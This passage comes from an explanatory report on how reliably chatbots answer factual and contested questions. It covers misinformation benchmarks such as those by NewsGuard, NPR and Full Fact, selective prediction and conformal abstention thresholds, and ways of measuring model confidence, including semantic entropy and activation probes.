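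ConflictScore gives every source equal weight, so a conspiracy website can make a settled question look contested. In one case, a model correctly answered that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum but not chewing it. It switched to the wrong answer after being shown that several pages described chewing as illegal.

### Chatbots and false claims

Most tests of finished chatbots use settled questions about which false claims circulate, because these are much easier to grade than contested ones. In August 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, tested ten AI tools for its *AI False Claims Monitor*. It gave each tool 30 prompts, three for each of ten false claims. One prompt was neutral, one assumed that the claim was true, and one was written as if by a malicious user trying to get around the tool's safeguards.

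Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that the tools repeated false claims in 35% of their answers, up from 18% a year earlier. The technology news site The Decoder reported that the share of prompts they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero over the same period. The share of correct answers must therefore have risen too, from about 51% to 65%, a gain of 14 points compared with 17 for false answers.

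The tools also became less reliable when they did answer. They repeated false claims in about 26% of the answers they gave in 2024 (18 out of 69) and 35% in 2025. NewsGuard attributed the increase partly to web search, which gave the tools more current information but also led them to unreliable sites, including Russian propaganda sites that imitated established newspapers.

CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* describes a 2026 health study in BMJ Open. In February 2025, the researchers asked five chatbots 50 questions each: ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. Experts rated 49.6% of the 250 answers as problematic, including 19.6% as highly problematic. The chatbots declined to answer only twice. They did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on nutrition, the category closest to the drinking question. Open-ended questions produced more highly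 problematic answers than questions with a single correct answer.

The researchers designed the questions to steer the chatbots towards misinformation or bad advice, and acknowledged that this may have made the error rate higher than in ordinary use. The models were also about a year and a half older than those in the tests from summer 2026.

In August 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) published an analysis of what several chatbots said about fake images and false claims. It asked the chatbots neutral questions before and after publishing its own fact checks. It recorded 39 major errors over five months, which is a count rather than a rate and so can't be compared with the percentages from other tests. Some chatbots kept giving false information after the fact checks were online. Full Fact has since started a regular benchmark, beginning with *Wrong on Sunday, right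 on Monday*.

NPR and NewsGuard found better results the same month. They wrote a neutral and a leading question about each of 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their supporters had spread since December 2025. Six popular chatbots with web access clearly debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. When asked why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, all six pointed out that the question was based on a false claim.

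NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search engines. A chatbot failed completely if it never challenged the false story, and a search engine failed if every relevant result on its first page repeated the story uncritically. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines. The AI summaries shown above search results did worse than both, and Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to debunk the stories most of the time.

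Some answers fell between success and failure. Meta AI treated a fabricated report about Ukrainian soldiers in France as a real magazine article and did not mention until the sixth paragraph that it could not find official confirmation. NPR did not count this as a successful debunking. A reader who stops after the first few lines would believe the story.

### Why the results differ

Chatbots may have improved between NewsGuard's 2025 test and its 2026 test with NPR, but differences between the tests could explain much of the gap in results.

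| Test | Questions | How they were worded | What counted as a failure | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, August 2025 | 10 false claims in the news | Neutral, leading and malicious | Repeating the claim, even with a caveat | 35% |
| Health study, February 2025 | 50 health questions | Designed to invite bad advice | Experts rated the answer as problematic | 50% |
| NPR and NewsGuard, July 2026 | 15 false stories from foreign states | Neutral and leading | Not clearly debunking the story | About 25% |

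The malicious prompts alone could explain the difference between the two NewsGuard tests. Suppose the tools in 2025 failed on 55% of the malicious prompts and 25% of the others (invented figures). The average would be 35%, and leaving out the malicious prompts would lower it to 25% even if the tools had not improved.

The results also depend on which chatbots are tested. NPR did not test the two worst performers in 2025, Inflection (57%) and Perplexity (47%). Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 31%. NewsGuard's *August AI Risk Briefing* reports that Chinese chatbots failed to debunk false claims related to China 53% of the time, so a test that included them could have produced much worse results.

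Timing probably helped the chatbots in NPR's test. Some of the stories were months old by July, so journalists had had time to publish corrections that a search could find. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools give false information more often when reliable sources are scarce. Full Fact set a harder test by asking some of its questions before it had published its own corrections. But some errors persisted after Full Fact published them, so a correction does not always fix the answer.

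The health study's figure is higher partly because it used a stricter standard. Its experts judged whole answers, including those to open-ended questions, while NPR checked only the main points of each story. An answer can reject a false claim and still contain poor advice.

### Five models and 1,000 claims

None of these tests measures how chatbots handle questions on which credible sources disagree. A widely discussed comparison of five models comes closer, because it used claims that people had sent to a fact-checking service, whether or not the claims had a clear answer. Kosta Jordanov, chief executive of Lenz, the company that runs the service, reported the comparison in *Beyond Benchmarks* on 21 May 2026 (Jordanov, 2026). Many readers learned of it from a summary on the forum LessWrong, *Frontier LLMs disagree on 67% of real-world fact-checks*.

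Jordanov had each model label 1,000 claims as true, mostly true, misleading or false. The models did not all choose the same label on 67% of the claims. On 21%, one model chose "true" and another "false".

The headline figure includes some trivial disagreements. In kostaj's Hacker News thread *Disagreement among frontier LLMs on real-world fact-checks*, a reader pointed to the claim that all almonds are grown in California, which one model labelled misleading and the rest labelled false. The prompt did not allow explanations, so the models could not show that they agreed on the facts.

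The revised version of *Beyond Benchmarks* (Jordanov, Yordanov and Jordanova, 2026), published on 7 August, tested newer models on new claims. It defined each label, replaced "misleading" with "mixed" and "mostly false", asked for a short explanation before each verdict, and gave all five models web search. The models still disagreed on 63% of 997 claims, but they gave opposite verdicts of "true" and "false" on only 3%. Because so much changed at once, the comparison can't show whether better models, clearer labels or web search reduced the extreme disagreements.

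Most of the remaining disagreements were small. For 40% of all claims, the two most different verdicts were one step apart, such as "true" and "mostly true". For 23%, they were at least two steps apart. The study had no answer key, so it could measure how often the five models agreed but not how often they were right, and all five could have agreed on a wrong verdict.

The models disagreed most about health. They disagreed on 75% of the health claims, compared with 54% of the history claims, and they differed by at least two steps on 30% of the health claims, compared with 13% for history. They still rated their confidence at 9 or 10 out of 10 for 76% of all their answers, so someone who asked only one model would seldom see a sign that another would disagree.

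There was no label for claims on which experts disagree. The closest was "mixed", which the prompt defined as having both accurate and inaccurate elements. That definition does not fit the claim that moderate drinking harms the heart, which may be entirely true or entirely false. Even a model that assessed the evidence perfectly would have had to choose a label that misdescribed it.

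## Answering only when the answer is likely to be right

A system that would get most museum questions wrong can still be reliable if it answers only the few it is likely to get right. Researchers call this selective prediction. The system produces an answer and a confidence score, a number used to rank answers by how likely they are to be right. It gives the answer if the score passes a threshold and abstains if it doesn't. The idea goes back at least to a 1957 paper by C. K. Chow on machines that recognise characters, cited in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020).

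### When an answer is worth the risk

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs L points and abstaining scores zero. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it has an expected score of

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L

This is above zero when p × (1 + L) > L, so the system should answer only if

p > L/(1 + L)

This is Chow's rule. The table applies it to three values of L and to an answer that is 80% likely to be right.

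| Cost of an error (L) | Answer only if p is above | Expected score of an 80% answer | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | +0.6 | Answer |
| 3 | 75% | +0.2 | Answer |
| 9 | 90% | −1.0 | Abstain |

L depends on what the user will do with the answer. A tourist who wonders how old a museum is loses little from a wrong year, so L might be 1. For someone ordering a plaque engraved with the year, L might be 9 or more. An answer that is 80% likely to be right is worth giving to the tourist but not to the person ordering the plaque, so any fixed threshold will be too strict for some users and too lax for others.

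A system that can search the web instead of abstaining should rely less on its memory. Suppose L is 3 and a search gives the right answer 90% of the time. Searching then has an expected score of 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, or 0.5 after deducting 0.1 for the delay. Answering from memory has to beat 0.5 instead of zero, which raises the threshold from 75% to 87.5%.

### The risk-coverage curve

Lowering the threshold raises coverage, the share of questions the system answers. It usually also raises selective risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk at every level of coverage.

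You can build one by hand from ten invented answers, six right and four wrong. You sort them by confidence, then lower the threshold to let through one more answer at a time.

| Answers given | Newest answer | Coverage | Wrong so far | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 10% | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | Right | 20% | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | Right | 30% | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | Wrong | 40% | 1 | 25% |
| 5 | Right | 50% | 1 | 20% |
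| 6 | Right | 60% | 1 | 17% |
| 7 | Wrong | 70% | 2 | 29% |
| 8 | Right | 80% | 2 | 25% |
| 9 | Wrong | 90% | 3 | 33% |
| 10 | Wrong | 100% | 4 | 40% |

The area under the curve summarises it in one number, and lower is better. With ten answers, it is roughly the average of the last column, which is 18.9%. A perfect ranking, with all six right answers first, would give 11.3%. A confidence score that couldn't separate right answers from wrong ones would rank them randomly, giving 40% on average.

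The curve rises unevenly. A developer who accepts a selective risk of up to 20% should let the system give six answers, even though the risk at four answers is above that limit. This unevenness makes it harder to guarantee an error rate.

To compare systems that abstain at different rates, researchers need the whole curve of accuracy against the share of questions attempted. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that attempts only 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right with one that attempts 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first model gives wrong answers to only 0.05% of all questions, compared with 8% for the second, but it gives right answers to only 4.95%, compared with 72%. These figures don't show which model is better at choosing what to answer, because the second might also reach 99% if it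 answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

### Calibration and discrimination

The ten answers also show why a calibrated score can be useless and a badly calibrated one useful. A score that gives all ten answers a confidence of 60% is perfectly calibrated but can't rank them. With L = 3, Chow's rule requires 75% confidence to answer, so the system abstains every time and scores zero.

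Suppose another, badly overconfident score gives the answers 99%, 98%, 97% and so on down to 90%, in the order of the table. Under the same rule, the system gives all ten answers and gets 6 − 4 × 3 = −6 points. If the developer raises the threshold to 97%, the system gives only the first three answers, all of them right, and gets 3 points. No threshold could achieve this result with the 60% score.

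AUROC measures this ability to discriminate. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The six right and four wrong answers form 24 pairs, and the second score puts the right answer higher in 20 of them, so its AUROC is 0.83. The 60% score has an AUROC of 0.5, the same as chance.

Developers can often repair calibration by checking what share of answers at each score are right and adjusting the scores to match. This usually leaves the order of the answers unchanged, so it doesn't improve discrimination. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, measured both effects on 2,000 trivia questions, using a model with 14 billion parameters and no web search. They got the original score by asking the model whether its own answer was true. They also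 trained a separate selector on 8,000 answers labelled right or wrong. The table gives averages over two thresholds, 65% and 85%.

| Confidence score | AUROC | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.779 | 71.0% | 35.7% |
| Original, recalibrated | 0.779 | 20.2% | 23.0% |
| Trained selector, recalibrated | 0.852 | 30.9% | 14.5% |

Recalibration reduced errors only by making the system answer far fewer questions. The selector ranked answers better and let the system answer more questions than the recalibrated score did, with fewer errors. At the 85% threshold, where the difference was largest, the system gave two of its 2,000 answers with the recalibrated score. With the selector it gave 21%, and 11% of those were wrong.

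### Setting a threshold on held-out questions

Chow's rule works directly only if the confidence score is a trustworthy probability. Otherwise, the developer can choose a threshold by testing the system on held-out questions, which have known answers and played no part in training. The lowest threshold that meets the target error rate on those questions may do so only by luck. In the ten-answer example, a threshold that lets through three answers gives no errors, but we shouldn't expect it to give none in future. *Conformal* methods add a margin to allow for this luck.

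Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, used one to decide when Google's Gemini Pro should abstain. It works as follows:

1. The developer collects n held-out questions, and the model answers each one. In the experiments, the confidence score depended on how many of ten further answers to the same question agreed with the first.
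2. For each possible threshold, the developer counts W, the number of questions the system would answer wrongly. Abstentions do not count as errors.
3. The developer picks the lowest threshold for which (W + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α, where α is the target.
4. The system applies that threshold to new questions.

With 200 held-out questions and a target of 10%, the formula allows 19 wrong answers, while the obvious method would allow 20. Allowing one fewer is enough to prove that a new question has at most a 10% chance of getting a wrong answer, averaged over the possible sets of held-out questions. With fewer than 19 held-out questions, no threshold could meet a 5% target, because 1/(n + 1) alone would exceed 5%.

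This works because a new question of the same kind as the 200 held-out ones, once shuffled in with them, is equally likely to be any of the 201. Its chance of getting a wrong answer is therefore the share of the 201 that the system answers wrongly. The developer doesn't yet know whether the system will answer the new question wrongly, so the formula counts it as wrong. This can only make the threshold stricter, and a stricter threshold never adds wrong answers.

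### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the system declines. A system that answers only 20% of questions and gets half of them wrong would meet a 10% target. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, object that users can see whether the system has answered, so what they need to know is how likely a given answer is to be right. They derive a lower limit for this:

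accuracy of given answers ≥ (share of right answers kept × overall accuracy)/(coverage + 1/(n + 1))

For example, suppose a model would get 50% of questions right if it answered them all, and that with a threshold it answers 40% of questions and keeps 64% of its right answers. With 999 held-out questions, the limit is 0.64 × 0.50/0.401, or 79.8%. The formula assumes the accuracy measured on the held-out questions is exact, so it is less dependable when there are few held-out questions.

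Limiting selective risk is harder than limiting wrong answers as a share of all questions, because selective risk can rise and then fall as the threshold drops, as it did with the ten answers. An earlier method kept a running total. For a 10% target, each wrong answer adds 0.9 and each right answer subtracts 0.1, so nine right answers offset one wrong one, as in Chow's rule with L = 9. The method then chose the lowest threshold at which the total was low enough. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives a case in which this method exceeds its target. The paper's corrected method starts from a threshold that met the target by some margin on separate questions, then lowers it by a limited amount. If the margin is small, the system can answer few additional questions.

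Another problem is that a guarantee averaged over possible sets of held-out questions may not hold for the one set a developer has. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) gives a stronger guarantee that the chosen threshold will, with high probability, keep selective risk below the target. The method works with any confidence score. One way to get such a guarantee is to use the Clopper–Pearson limit, the highest true error rate that could plausibly have produced so few errors. If the true error rate were 10%, 29 answers in a row would all be right only 4.7% of the time (0.9²⁹). A developer who checks 29 answers and finds no errors can therefore be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 10%.

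*SAFER* (Wang, Fan and Wang, 2025) uses the Clopper–Pearson limit for a system that returns a list of possible answers. The first stage uses held-out questions to find how many answers the model must generate for the list to contain an acceptable one often enough. If even the maximum number is too few, the system abstains. The second stage sets a threshold that removes doubtful answers from the list without removing too many acceptable ones. With allowed failure rates of 5% and 10% for the two stages, the combined limit is 14.5%. On trivia questions, Llama-3.1-8B's lists lacked an acceptable answer 13.2% of the time.

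In one setting, the second stage cut the average list from 7.9 answers to 5.5. That may help someone who can check each answer, but a user given several possible founding years still does not know when the museum opened. A guarantee that the list will usually contain the right year is much weaker than a guarantee that a single answer will usually be right.

### What the average hides

All these guarantees are averages over many questions. The invented figures below show how a system can meet a 10% target for selective risk and still be wrong about rare facts most of the time.

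| Type of question answered | Answers given | Wrong | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common facts | 800 | 40 | 5% |
| Rare facts | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| All | 850 | 70 | 8.2% |

The arithmetic and the guarantee are correct, but a system with a certified error rate below 10% will probably give a wrong answer to a user who asks about a small museum.

The guarantees also assume that future questions resemble the held-out ones. Rare facts make up about 6% of the answers in the table. If the error rates for both types stayed the same but the share of rare facts rose above 9%, selective risk would exceed the target. If half the answers a local historian received were about rare facts, selective risk would be 32.5%.

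In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) gave three small models school science questions with four possible answers. They set one threshold for answering across all questions, with a 10% limit on errors. When they moderately changed the mix of easy and hard questions, errors exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials.

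A guarantee can also fail when the system changes. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested models whose configuration changed after researchers had set the threshold. It checked how often sets of possible answers contained the right one, which should happen 90% of the time. The rate was generally close to 90% when the configurations matched, but it was far lower for some mismatched pairs. The same kind of mismatch could be harmless for one model and serious for another, so developers may need to repeat the test whenever they change a chatbot.

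Recent and contested facts cause different problems. If a developer tests a system on football coaches in June, some answers in the key will be wrong by December. The model may still give the old names with high confidence, so they will pass the threshold. For the question about moderate drinking, the developer can't set a threshold this way because there is no agreed answer to count as right. A conformal guarantee is therefore easier to apply to the founding year of a museum than to the current coach or the effects of alcohol.

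Ideally, each individual question would have a guaranteed error rate, but Ye, Pan and Li (2026) point out in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* that exact guarantees of this kind are impossible without further assumptions. A developer can only measure an error rate over several questions and has to assume that the new question is similar enough to them.

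### Separate thresholds for different types of question

A more realistic solution is to set a separate threshold for each type of question. In the table above, rare facts would need a much stricter threshold than common ones. For each group, Salem and colleagues' method sets the lowest threshold that keeps the Clopper–Pearson limit within the target. It first applies the threshold for the question's most specific group. If the answer doesn't pass, or that group has too few held-out questions, it uses the threshold for a broader group.

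They compared this with a single threshold when the mix of questions stayed the same.

| Model | Coverage, one threshold | Coverage, group thresholds | Trials over 10% errors, one threshold | Trials over 10% errors, group thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84.9% | 47.8% | 11.0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.5% | 47.5% | 9.0% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29.4% | 8.4% | 9.4% | 3.0% |

Group thresholds made the error limit much more dependable, but the share of questions answered fell by 37 percentage points for Qwen and 22 for Llama. Selective risk also fell to about 2% for both models, far below the permitted 10%, so the method declined many questions it could have answered without exceeding the limit. About 11 points of Qwen's drop came from the extra caution needed to guarantee the limit for several groups at once.

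This test grouped questions by difficulty, which the researchers inferred from each model's own confidence. When they repeated the changed-mix test with difficulty levels based on a different model's scores, a single threshold still failed. A system that groups questions by the rarity of the fact would first need a way to tell how rare a fact is.

Separate thresholds also require more held-out questions. Salem and colleagues ignored any group with fewer than 30, which is close to the minimum. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 10%, a developer needs at least 29 answers that pass the threshold without an error. If one is wrong, the minimum rises to 46. With five groups, dividing the permitted 5% chance of failure equally among them raises the error-free minimum to 44 answers per group.

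For rare facts, the developer needs far more questions than that, because few answers will pass the threshold. Suppose only one in five answers about museums passes. To get 29 passing answers, the developer would have to check the founding years of about 145 museums. The answer key must also be very accurate. If 5% of its years were wrong, there would be only a 23% chance that all 29 were right. Questions about rare facts benefit most from their own threshold, but they are the hardest to collect and check.

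How strict the threshold should be for hard questions depends on whether the system gives one answer or a set of possible answers. A system that gives a single answer needs to be stricter with hard questions. Ye and colleagues built a system that returns a set and varies the threshold with features of the question. Their method gave harder questions a looser threshold, which makes the set larger and more likely to contain a right answer.

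### Questions unlike the held-out ones

Kamath and colleagues studied how a system performs on unfamiliar questions. They trained BERT, an early language model, to find answers to questions in Wikipedia paragraphs, then tested it on an equal mix of similar questions and questions from one of five other collections. It answered 81% of the similar questions correctly, but only 18–48% of those from the other collections.

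The model was also overconfident on unfamiliar questions. When it gave an answer a probability of 60%, the answer was right about 80% of the time for familiar questions and 45% for unfamiliar ones. A single threshold therefore let through too many answers to unfamiliar questions. To keep 80% of its answers right, the system could answer only 48% of the questions.

The researchers then trained a small program to predict the model's errors from seven features, including the length of the passage and the model's five highest probabilities. They trained it on the familiar questions and on one of the other collections, but never the one used in the test. With it, the system could answer 56% of questions at the same accuracy. A perfect ranking would have let it answer 75%. The program helped little when all the questions came from the same source, because it mainly improved comparisons between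 familiar and unfamiliar questions.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, because BERT is tiny by current standards and was given the relevant passage. The answer keys also made the system look worse than it was. In one sample of 100 confident answers marked wrong, 62 were acceptable answers that the key did not list.

Terven and colleagues found that the problem remains with a newer model. They applied the selector they had trained on trivia, unchanged, to 500 questions from NQ-Open, another collection of factual questions. It still ranked answers better than the original score, with an AUROC of 0.787 versus 0.648, but its probabilities were far too high. At the 65% threshold, 46% of the answers it let through were wrong, although Chow's rule requires each answer's chance of error to be below 35%. At the 85% threshold, 34% were wrong instead of less than 15%. Under the study's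 scoring, the system would have done better by declining every question.

The automatic grading had also counted some right answers among those errors. After a person reviewed a sample of the answers with help from ChatGPT, the system's score rose to just below zero, too close to zero to tell whether answering was better or worse than always abstaining. The true score could be higher because the other answers were not reviewed.

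Thresholds set on one test sometimes work well on another. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) set thresholds on LongFact, a test of long factual texts, and applied them to FactScore, a similar test. Error rates were somewhat higher on FactScore but stayed broadly in line with the targets, especially the strict ones, possibly because the two tests are so similar. Kamath and colleagues likewise found that their program improved results most when its training examples resembled the unfamiliar questions. Developers who expect a new kind of question can therefore benefit from checking even a modest number of answers to similar questions.

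## What a model's own confidence reveals

A threshold works only as well as the confidence score it applies to. Developers can compute a score from a model's output by using token probabilities, prompting the model to rate its confidence, or comparing several of its answers to the same question. If they have access to the model's weights, they can also examine its internal states for signs that it lacks the answer.

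### Token probabilities

The score that takes the least computation uses probabilities the model has already produced. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. Suppose a model writes a museum's founding year, 1887, as two tokens, with a probability of 90% for "18" and 30% for "87". The whole answer has a probability of only 27%, even though the model's confidence in the century was 90%.

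Long answers get low probabilities just because they have more tokens, so researchers often average over the tokens instead. The probabilities also depend on the choice of words, which averaging doesn't fix. A model that always answers Paris may still divide the probability among "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". Some providers of commercial models don't release these probabilities.

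### Asking the model how sure it is

Users can ask a chatbot to state its confidence as a percentage, which takes only a few extra tokens. These percentages tend to be too high, and too similar for right and wrong answers. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), stated confidence averaged 93% for right answers and 84% for wrong ones before the researchers trained the model to do better.

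A model's accuracy is a poor guide to how well its stated confidence matches its chance of being right. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 leading models on 200 questions, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Several models scored worse than a baseline that guesses at random but states its confidence accurately, while two scored better than the human tester.

*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points to a possible reason, citing Kumaran's finding, also from 2026, that stated confidence predicts whether a model will answer or abstain far better than it predicts whether the answer is right. The percentage may therefore reflect how likely the model is to answer more than how likely it is to be right. In the test of dated financial facts, GPT-5's denials of knowledge were also misleading, since it often went on to pick the right value.

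It also matters when the model gives its estimate. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) found that estimates are generally worse when made before answering, which is when a system deciding whether to search would ideally have them. In mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4.6's AUROC rose from 0.50, no better than chance, to 0.79 when it gave its confidence after solving the problem. The gains for factual recall were modest, probably because writing down a year reveals much less about a question's difficulty than working through a math problem does.

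A developer can also estimate a model's confidence without relying on a stated percentage. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) showed a model its own answer and asked whether it was (A) true or (B) false. Their score, P(True), was the probability the model gave to "(A)". It worked better on short answers when the model first saw five of its own answers to the same question, which gave it alternatives to compare. Terven and colleagues' original score came from a similar question.

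Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer correctly. They called the predicted probability P(IK), for "I know". They had the model write 30 answers to each training question and used the share that were correct as the target, so 20 correct answers gave a target of 67%. On new trivia questions, P(IK) from a model with 52 billion parameters reached an AUROC of 0.864.

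The score was less dependable on other tasks. When the model had trained only on trivia, the score's AUROC was 0.624 on math word problems and 0.606 on predicting the last word of a passage. Training on a wider range of tasks raised these to 0.752 and 0.853. The score also rose when the prompt included a text relevant to the question, so it didn't depend only on how hard the question looked.

### Comparing repeated answers

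A model that remembers a fact should give the same answer every time, while one that is guessing should give different answers. A developer can therefore ask the same question ten times and count how many answers agree, as Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues did with Gemini Pro.

The method works without access to the model's internals, but generating ten answers takes about ten times as much compute as generating one. The score is also coarse, as *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) notes. With ten answers, the share that match the most common answer can take only ten values.

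To count agreement, the developer has to decide which answers are the same. Semantic entropy solves this by grouping answers by meaning, then measuring how widely they spread across the groups. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, describe a version that needs only the text of the answers:

1. The model answers the question ten times.
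2. A language model compares the answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other, given the question.
3. The developer calculates p, the share of answers in each group, and adds up −p × ln p over all the groups.

Suppose ten answers to the museum question give 1887 five times, 1891 three times and 1902 twice. The semantic entropy is

−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03

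| Ten answers (invented) | Sizes of the groups | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Capital: Paris every time, in three wordings | 10 | 0 |
| Museum: three different years | 5, 3, 2 | 1.03 |
| Museum: ten different years | 1 each | 2.30 |

If the developer grouped the answers by wording instead, the model could look as uncertain about the capital as about the museum. Four answers of "Paris", three of "It's Paris" and three of "The capital of France is Paris" would have an entropy of 1.09.

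Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six models and five sets of questions. Its average AUROC was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping and 0.698 for P(True). It performed about equally well on models with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters.

The grouping can go wrong, particularly with dates. When the researchers asked Llama 2 when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, it sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". Both are right, but the year does not imply the exact day, so the method put them in different groups and flagged a correct answer as unreliable.

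The method can also check longer texts. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. A program split the biographies into 150 claims and wrote questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 answered each question three more times, and the researchers measured whether the new answers matched the claim. This method identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true.

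Semantic entropy can only expose errors that vary from one answer to the next. A model that has learned a mistake from its training text may repeat it in all ten answers, and the semantic entropy will then be zero. Farquhar and colleagues say that the method is not suited to such errors.

### How well the scores work

*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 ways of measuring uncertainty. The table shows some of the paper's results on trivia questions with a small model of 1.7 billion parameters.

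| Confidence score | Extra work for each question | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated in words | The model gives an estimate | 0.58 |
| P(True) | The model judges its answer | 0.65 |
| Probability of the whole answer | None | 0.68 |
| Semantic entropy | Several more answers and comparisons | 0.70 |
| Average probability per token | None | 0.71 |
| Repeated answers combined with self-evaluation | Several more answers and a judgement | 0.72 |

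Semantic entropy did no better here than the average token probability, which requires no extra computation. The length of the answers may explain the difference from Farquhar and colleagues' results. They asked for full sentences, which the model can word in many ways. Trivia answers are often just a name or a date, so their wording hardly varies and grouping them by meaning changes little.

In Ou and colleagues' comparison, two other measures of agreement among repeated answers did best over all the models and tasks. Self-evaluation improved with model size, so the low figures for stated confidence and P(True) are partly due to this model's small size. In Xi and colleagues' tests, a 14-billion-parameter model reached an AUROC of 0.825 on trivia with stated confidence alone. However, *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) found that, averaged over five models, token probability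 and semantic uncertainty discriminated better than confidence expressed in words on every set of questions.

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, reviewed published results and found that AUROC mostly lies between 0.70 and 0.85 for realistic factual questions. They also simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 that gets 25% of its answers wrong. To cut its error rate to 5%, it would have to withhold 52% of its right answers. Out of 100 answers, 75 of them right, it would give about 36 right answers and two wrong ones.

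With an AUROC of 0.85, a system would still withhold about 28% of its right answers. The loss falls below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or above, which Yona and colleagues say no method has reached on questions that depend heavily on knowledge. A developer who relies on these scores alone therefore has to accept either a fair number of errors or a system that often withholds correct answers.

### Probes

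As a model processes text, each of its layers produces thousands of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that predicts something from these numbers, such as whether the model's answer is right. Unlike generating repeated answers, running a probe adds almost no computation to a reply, but it requires access to the activations.

Xi and colleagues trained a probe for each of two models that reason before they answer. They had each model answer trivia questions and recorded its activations between the reasoning and the final answer. They labelled each answer right or wrong, then used 10,000 training questions to fit a weight for every number in the activations. To score a new answer, the probe multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the answer is right.

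Without retraining the probes, the researchers then tested them on three other sets of questions. The table shows the average gap between confidence and accuracy for Qwen3-14B, in percentage points.

| Questions | Right answers | Gap for stated confidence | Gap for the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (same kind as in training) | 73% | 17.8 | 1.5 |
| EntityQuestions | 27% | 52.9 | 1.4 |
| NQ-Open | 44% | 43.6 | 7.8 |
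| SimpleQA Verified | 7% | 66.1 | 7.5 |

The probe stayed fairly accurate even when the model got almost everything wrong, while the stated confidence hardly changed. This is better than some earlier results, such as Farquhar and colleagues' tests, in which a similar classifier did worse on questions unlike those it was trained on and had an average AUROC of only 0.687. On mathematical problems, Xi and colleagues' probe still ranked answers usefully, but its probabilities were no longer accurate.

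A probe is much better at recognising which questions a model can answer than at choosing among several answers to one question. When Xi and colleagues used a probe to pick the best of several answers, it did about as well as taking the most common one. Its AUROC for ranking answers to the same question was about 0.65. This weakness matters little for abstention, where the system only has to decide whether to trust the model on the question.

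### Familiar names and the decision to answer

A model may answer a question even when its activations contain signs that it lacks an answer. Anthropic's 2025 study *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* found part of the explanation. As Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) summarise it in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, a circuit inside the model makes it decline by default, and activation patterns that mark a name as familiar suppress this circuit. If they suppress it by mistake, the model makes up an answer. Anthropic's researchers produced both refusals and made-up answers by altering these parts of the model.

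This mechanism would explain errors on rare facts about well-known subjects. A famous bridge's name could be familiar enough to stop the model from declining to answer, even if the model never learned what year the bridge opened. An unknown museum's name should be less likely to have this effect.

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied the decision to answer or abstain in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They mixed answerable questions with questions that have no definite answer and questions whose accompanying text lacks the necessary information. Just before each reply began, they compared the model's scores for the most likely first token of an answer and the most likely first token of an abstention. In 97.6% of cases, the model then did whichever had the higher score.

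The difference between the two scores separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, but the models still favoured answering 27% of the unanswerable ones.

The researchers put an adjustable gate on each component of the models to find which components affected the decision to answer or decline. They trained the gates to favour answering the answerable questions and declining the others. They then pushed all the gates open in one run and closed in another. A component mattered to the decision if its gate resisted the push, which was true of about 5% of components in a typical model.

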